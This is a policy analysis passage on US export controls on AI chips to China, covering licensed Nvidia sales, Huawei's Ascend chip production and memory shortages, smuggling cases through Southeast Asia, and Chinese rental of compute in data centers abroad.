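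If the aim is denial, the test is whether the people the controls target get the chips at all. The military concerns of 2022 require this test. BIS says even small quantities matter, so a few hundred chips in a weapons laboratory would be a failure even if China's best chatbots were years behind. The relevant evidence is therefore about who ends up with the chips, and the performance of Chinese models has very little bearing on it.

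If the aim is delay, the controls work to the extent that a Chinese developer reaches a given capability later than it would have without them. For example, if a developer matches an American model 12 months after its release and would otherwise have needed eight, the controls have delayed it by four months. The fact that it eventually caught up does not count against them. Nobody can observe the eight-month figure, so any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about it.

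How useful those four months are depends on what people do with them. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security hoped that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced model weights would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures. If nobody does that work, a delay is much less useful, although it may still have military value.

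The American lead over China depends on progress in both countries. It can persist for reasons unrelated to export controls, and it can shrink even while the controls work as intended if American developers slow down. The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured by the best model, total compute or sales. The 50 percent cap in the January 2026 rule keeps the United States ahead in H200s but does not guarantee a lead in total compute, because it leaves out Huawei's chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

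Suppose BIS licenses 100,000 H200s for a Chinese internet company. If the aim is to deny China such chips, the sale is a failure. If the aim is delay, the sale is a setback, and a bigger one if the buyer had few chips before. If the aim is to keep a lead, whether the sale helps depends on how many chips the company would otherwise have bought from Huawei, how good those chips would have been, and whether Nvidia's extra revenue speeds up American development more than the H200s speed up the buyer's.

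## Chips China buys legally or makes itself

Since 2022 Nvidia has sold Chinese customers whichever chips US rules allowed at the time. Many of the A800s and H800s it sold before October 2023 are still in Chinese data centers. The weaker H20, which replaced them, sold well until the US government's letter of April 2025. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter in which the letter arrived.

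### The H20's failed return

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license H20 sales to China again, and in August it announced that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had not yet published a regulation for the 15 percent arrangement. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

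Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s. According to VectorShift, which summarizes company earnings calls, Nvidia said the large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. By then Beijing was resisting the sales too. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

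### H200s held up in Hong Kong

The H200, which President Trump allowed to be sold to China in December 2025, has more than six times the H20's TPP. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data center chips in China.

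Some H200s did arrive that autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. In July, the technology publication The Information had reported that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

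The researcher Erich Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 11, 2026 (Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That would fit four companies having received 10,000 each, though he may have drawn on the same reporting. Six days later, Kress disclosed that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25. That would be about 80,000 H200s, assuming $30,000 per chip. Both figures could be right if around half of the chips were still in Hong Kong, which counts as part of China under US export rules.

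The figure of 600,000 is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the same price, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia said it had sold in the quarter. Nvidia or its partners may still own most of them, or the anonymous sources may have the number wrong. But even a tenth of that stockpile would exceed Grunewald's estimate for the mainland, so Beijing's import limits probably held back more chips by the autumn than the American license terms did. Demand was strong, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier.

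Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included no further sales of them there. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. She had become interim chief executive days earlier, after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned. The January licensing policy was still in force, so Nvidia itself chose to stop, though it may have been under pressure.

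ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation graphics card that complies with the export rules, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for, which would be about 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. If the card's TPP is below 4,800, the limit for exempt workstation cards, each is worth at most 0.3 of an H100, and the deliveries would total at most about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

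### Making chips without the best machines

SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips, lacks lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength can print fine patterns in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC instead prints the patterns in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. The research institute Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2030.

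The other manufacturing problem is yield, the share of dies on a silicon wafer that work. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large AI chip may contain several.) If defects are scattered at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger. In one example, Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

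Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. With the defect density from Epoch AI's example, the formula gives yields of 18 percent for the larger die and 35 percent for the smaller one, so the change would nearly double the usable share of each wafer. Actual yields may be better, since manufacturers can often switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest. A smaller die has less room for arithmetic circuits, but Huawei probably accepted that to make more chips.

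Even so, wafer supply is probably not Huawei's main constraint at present. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei could get millions of Ascend dies from 20,000 or fewer. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. It obtained them through an intermediary, despite the export controls.

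### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer, and its stacked layers are hard to connect reliably. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies rushed to buy more than 10 million stacks before the restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that these stacks were enough for one to two million Ascend chips and would run out during 2026.

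China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM, and its output is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply Huawei with enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying where it came from. Epoch AI's figure may therefore be too high, or some of Huawei's HBM may be foreign.

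Huawei has responded to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making two versions of the Ascend 950. A model answering a request first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece. The 950PR is meant for the first stage and uses cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT is meant for work that needs fast memory and uses HBM.

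### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table breaks this down by chip and memory type. In the last column, each 950 counts as half an H100, which follows from Epoch AI's method, and the 910C accounts for the rest of the 880,000.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
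| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The estimate for the 910C includes about 150,000 chips that Huawei can make only because it used smuggled memory in 2025 instead of drawing on part of its stockpile. Together with the last row, this means that nearly a fifth of the 880,000 H100-equivalents depends on smuggling, and the total would be roughly 720,000 without it. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

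Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent if Huawei's were at the high end of its confidence interval and Nvidia's at the low end.

Other counts of Huawei's chips are of the same order of magnitude. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. In 2025, Bloomberg described an earlier plan for up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. Outsiders' estimates are not fully independent of these reports, because Epoch AI takes its figure for the 950PR from press coverage of Huawei's plans.

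Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs HBM. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are expanding their production too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate, each as fast as an H100, would be under 4 percent of that.

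### An Ascend 950DT next to a B300

The Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion, or 6.75 times as many. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller: the Ascend has 4 terabytes per second and the B300 has 8. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Buying an Ascend therefore makes more sense for generating text than for training.

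Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance, while Epoch AI rates the 950 at half an H100. The difference seems to come from how many bits each number uses. The 950 is about as fast with 4-bit numbers as the H100 is with 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which both chips can process, the 950 is half as fast. A developer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers will therefore get more out of the 950 than Epoch AI's rating suggests.

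Software widens the gap in practice. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is less mature and harder to work with. On paper the older 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performed about 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help.

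Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 late in 2026. In the larger system, data traveling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested, so performance depends on how well programmers keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

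Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Do the controls build up Chinese rivals?

Nvidia has long argued that if American companies cannot sell to China, their Chinese competitors get the customers, the revenue to develop better chips, and users who find and fix faults in their software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, and that separate restrictions on manufacturing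 equipment and memory limit what Chinese factories can produce, however many customers they have.

Market shares seem to support Nvidia's argument. Huang has said the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for data center AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for that year, according to Tom's Hardware. That much revenue could fund a lot of chip development, though Nvidia took in eight times as much from all its products in a single quarter.

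Huawei's output is a better test of whether the controls have strengthened it than its market share, which rises when Nvidia leaves even if Huawei makes no more chips. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, so Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 would be about a threefold increase in two years. Much of the growth up to 2025 depended on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei got through gaps in the controls or before they took effect. Half of the chips in the 2026 estimate use slower memory. These figures show strong demand for Chinese chips, but they suggest that the restrictions on manufacturing and memory are limiting production.

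Huawei already has more demand for its Ascend chips than it can supply, so it is unlikely to have any left unsold if Chinese companies buy H200s. In the short run, licensed H200 sales therefore add to China's compute and replace very little of it. If all 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong reached the mainland, they would add about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's entire production in 2026.

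The Chinese government would probably have promoted Chinese chips even without the controls. It set up a national fund to develop the country's chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and it has restricted H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to license. Chinese companies were much less interested in switching. They bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia until the controls began, and they still order its products in the millions, so without the controls the government would have had a harder time getting them to use Chinese chips. The controls may also have made Beijing more reluctant to depend on American chips, by showing that Washington was prepared to cut off the supply.

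Nvidia's argument is more convincing for the longer term. Epoch AI thinks the controls have seriously slowed Huawei, but it also describes how they could help the company. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find weaknesses that Huawei can then fix in CANN and in later designs. Memory may also become less of a constraint. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, but Epoch AI calculates 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei would be making more than half as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia did in 2026.

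The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Licensing H200s would give Chinese developers more compute now and might take customers from Huawei later, once Huawei can make enough chips to need those customers. It would not loosen the restrictions on lithography machines and memory, which the United States could keep or tighten whatever it decides about Nvidia's sales.

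## How chips are smuggled into China through Southeast Asia

Chinese companies can buy smuggled Nvidia chips when they want more or faster ones than the US and Chinese governments let them import. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have described several similar schemes. A company outside China, often little known, orders servers and tells the supplier it will use them itself. The supplier delivers them to a country where the sale looks ordinary, and someone then ships them on to a buyer in China.

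Two people have pleaded guilty in the largest American cases. Many of the other accusations have not gone to trial, and some defendants deny them.

### An order from a little-known company

The biggest case concerns Supermicro, a California server maker. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers in its name. The company, referred to as "Company-1," bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

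Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI program, and named Alibaba as one of several final customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing when Quartz (2026) covered the report in May. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips.

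The size of the orders could have raised suspicion at Supermicro or Nvidia. Grunewald calculates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier could have asked to see the data center. Supermicro had a compliance team to check such things, but the people accused of deceiving that team included a member of the company's board. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and it told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

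Nvidia often sells through server makers like Supermicro, so it depends partly on them to know who the final customer is. When Bloomberg named OBON, Nvidia told Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly with the rules and will keep working with the government to enforce them. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own customer checks, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

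Some of the buyers in smaller cases were much less plausible than a national AI company. One in Tampa, Florida, was called Janford Realtor. Another was Hao Global in Texas, which the US attorney there called "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). A seller has little commercial reason to look closely at such customers, because it earns the same amount whoever ends up with the chips, and a competitor may take any order it turns down.

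### The declared end user

Until November 2026, a company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent could usually buy these servers without an American license, as long as the servers were not going on to China. Suppliers often relied almost entirely on the buyer's word about that. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders internally.

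Similar statements are at the center of the main case in Singapore. It concerns three companies known together as Aperia. 

Prosecutors have charged Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, its chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, and its head of sales, Aaron Woon, with fraud and money laundering. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), they conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, as Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*.

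Grunewald describes Aperia as one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia, and a cloud company has an obvious reason to order many servers. A fourth defendant, the Chinese national Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to others. Such a claim is hard for a supplier to disprove because a leasing company does not need to use the chips itself.

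Police say two companies linked to a fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, purportedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Shi faces 41 charges, one per transaction. The police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million from the alleged fraud.

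None of the three suppliers is known to have reported a problem, and Singapore opened its investigation after an anonymous tip. A supplier that was deceived may not have broken any US rule, so the main legal risk falls on the buyer who lied.

### Delivery and inspection

The supplier or the US government can still inspect servers after delivery. Supermicro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025. Prosecutors say the auditors were shown thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, and that the real servers had already gone to China.

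The Commerce Department later arranged an inspection of its own. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas at a warehouse Company-1 had rented, and put labels and serial numbers on them. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Both Supermicro and the government therefore checked this customer, whether because they had doubts or as a matter of routine. But the audit came about three months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe. An inspector who counts boxes in a warehouse can also miss a replica. Servers still in their boxes are a warning sign, though, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out, and a company that had really spent $2.5 billion on them would want to switch them on quickly.

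American inspectors also have limited powers abroad. When BIS officials visited the cloud company Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, the check was voluntary, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026).

### Onward shipment

Supermicro often assembled Company-1's servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan before delivery in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants may have been rushing to beat May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun requiring licenses for most of Southeast Asia.

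The logistics company and customs officers along the way had a chance to notice such a shipment, but local law determined whether officers could act on it. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charged the Aperia defendants with deceiving their suppliers rather than with sending chips to China. In Taiwan, re-exporting the chips to China is not in itself a crime, according to *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* (Zafar, 2026).

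Singapore's police also had trouble tracing the servers. They knew that the companies under investigation, including Megaspeed, had exported servers to Malaysia, but they needed records from the supplier, Supermicro, and from other governments to learn whether the servers had gone further. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Supermicro gave only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little. Supermicro maintains that it cooperated. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) covers the dispute. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. The US government put the company on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

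The dispute is surprising because the US government has pressed Southeast Asian governments to do more about smuggling. American investigators may have held back because they had their own criminal case involving Supermicro's staff, but neither side has said so.

Governments in the region have nonetheless become more active against chip smuggling. Taiwanese prosecutors detained the general manager of Albatron, a distributor of American technology, on suspicion of smuggling Supermicro servers (Chen 2026, *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe*). In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's fastest chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*).

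In October, Malaysian customs seized AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport and linked them to a smuggling syndicate (Evertiq, *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network*, 2026). There were 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, or about $400,000 per server. The seizure suggests that customs officers in a transit country can stop a shipment, at least when they know what to look for.

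Some shipments appear in ordinary trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 per shipment on average, which is less than the value of one of the servers that Malaysia seized.

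C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Its data would miss a smuggler who describes the cargo falsely. Prosecutors say $510 million in servers went to China within about three weeks. That is 38 times the value of everything C4ADS found in three years of shipments.

### Who receives the chips

Buyers in China pay enough to make smuggling profitable. In October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server sold there for over $800,000, so middlemen who paid as much as $400,000 for it abroad would make more than $400,000 before other expenses. Nobody in China has a duty to enforce American law, so evidence of these sales comes mainly from researchers and journalists.

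C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Companies without the usual credentials sold the chips as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

Fifty-six chips would make hardly any difference to a company training a frontier model. They matter more for the military aims of the 2022 controls, because BIS considers even small quantities dangerous if weapons researchers have them. But C4ADS does not show that any of these chips were used for weapons work, and a university with defense ties also does plenty of civilian research.

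Lava, an Israeli security firm, says it detected 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, enough for four eight-chip servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The B300 is too fast to qualify for the lenient license policy of January 2026. But Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, and a Chinese telecom company's network can extend outside China, so the finding is weaker evidence of smuggling than the headline suggests.

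A report about Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, would be more important if true. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the servers belong to a drone distributor, and their previous owner was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings.

If the companies' documents for financiers are accurate, at least one leading Chinese developer uses chips that were probably smuggled, without having bought any itself. Unlikely middlemen would then be operating inside China as well as in Southeast Asia. Companies that own such servers seem confident enough to mention them to financiers, but a company seeking money may also exaggerate what it owns or who its customers are. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

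### The American cases so far

The table lists the main federal cases of 2025 and 2026. The figures for Earthmade Computer and the chip counts for Janford Realtor come from Dennis, and the figures for Hao Global come from a U.S. Department of Justice release. The remaining details come from two other department releases, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

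| Case | Chips or servers | Value | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s sent through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped 50 H200s | $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
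| Supermicro | Servers with H200s and B200s | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in about three weeks | Three people charged in March 2026; one guilty plea, one not guilty plea |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Chips sought from a California company for shipment through Thailand | Millions of dollars | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers sent through Kuala Lumpur | $300 million | Charges made public in October 2026 |

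Dennis adds up four of these cases and gets about $974 million, counting only $510 million from the Supermicro case. Including all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases would bring the total to almost $3 billion, but the Justice Department has not said how much of those purchases reached China.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Sun admitted three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice, and that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

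Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed broadly as prosecutors describe it, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did, which is a matter for the trial.

Three months after Hsu's plea, BIS agreed to consider licensing sales to China of the H200, a chip he had exported illegally. Chinese companies can now buy H200s legally, at least in principle, so smugglers have more reason to concentrate on the faster B200 and B300.

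### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware. The company has also argued that smuggled systems are a poor investment because data centers need service and support, which it provides only for authorized products.

In mid-May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. Prosecutors date the $510 million in Supermicro shipments to the weeks just before he said this. Huang may well not have known about them, but his assurance turned out to be unreliable.

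Whether smuggling is marginal depends on the comparison. Even the largest known case is tiny relative to Nvidia's sales. At $400,000 per server, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 6,200 servers, or 50,000 chips. Based on Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, Nvidia ships far more than that in an average month.

Nvidia's description is accurate about its own business, but it is a poor measure of how much smuggling helps China. The $510 million would have paid for about 10,000 chips, five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If most of Company-1's 50,000 chips reached China, this one scheme supplied more than the 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks had entered the mainland under license by November 2026.

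The argument about support has some merit, because a buyer of smuggled servers cannot send a broken one back to Nvidia, and large training clusters have frequent failures. The problem is probably worst for Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack. These are hard to install without the supplier's help and much harder to run than an eight-chip server.

Buyers of smuggled chips seem to manage without official support. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that the chips break and that owners can get them fixed. Smugglers in the larger cases dealt in complete servers, so their customers did not have to assemble systems from parts. Buyers would also be unlikely to pay twice the foreign price for hardware they could not keep running. Lack of support makes a smuggled chip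 less useful than a legal one, but there is no public measurement of how much less.

Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers after the investigations into Supermicro (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). In November 2026 it told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries (Thailand Business News, 2026, *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries*). Nvidia's willingness to give up these sales suggests that it does not consider smuggling trivial, although it may simply have been making sure that it complied with a new rule. News of the freeze came a week after BIS began requiring licenses for Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia.

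## Chinese use of chips in data centers abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia's fastest chips without bringing any of them into China. Its subsidiary in another country can buy and install the chips there, or the developer can rent them from a company with no Chinese parent. The two routes would work almost the same way for the engineers using the chips, but US law has treated them very differently since 2023.

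### When each route was lawful

Until November 2023, a Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary could order H100s for a data center in Singapore or Malaysia without a license. BIS then extended the license requirement to buyers with a Chinese parent company.

Chinese companies could keep renting chips abroad for three more years because BIS did not consider renting an export. To BIS, exporting meant sending something abroad, such as hardware or software code. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a company could let foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. By the same reasoning, a customer in Shanghai who sends a training program to a data center in Malaysia and gets a finished model back has not received a chip. In May 2025,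 BIS warned that a cloud company might need a license if it knew that a Chinese customer's model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but this did not affect ordinary commercial training.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) says BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. But most shipments to Southeast Asia needed no license, so BIS would first have had to require one. It had even less power over data centers in the United States, because selling a chip to an American company at home is not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the perceived gap in BIS's authority helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House.

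| Period | Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Rental from a company with no Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No license in most countries | No license |
| November 2023 to November 2026 | License, with a presumption of denial | Usually no license |
| Since November 19, 2026 | License, with a presumption of denial | License for the chips above 12,000,000 TPP, with case-by-case review |

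Even now, a Chinese company that wants several thousand chips in Malaysia has a better chance of renting them than of owning them.

### The lull after May 2025

Licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule would have let BIS ask who would use the chips shipped to Southeast Asia. But the bureau decided not to enforce the rule, and the replacement came out 18 months later. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

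Two of the rentals that became public during the lull illustrate the scale. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. A month later Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan, who describes both deals, adds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

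The Commerce Department was also doing less to restrict individual companies. By November 2026, it had not added a company to the Entity List for more than a year, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Curi and Caputo say the department slowed down to avoid antagonizing China. In 2025, China had responded to the Affiliates Rule and American tariffs with broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year.

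The department points to its criminal cases instead. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) count seventeen defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These prosecutions are a real enforcement effort, but they do not affect rentals, which were mostly legal.

### How a rental works

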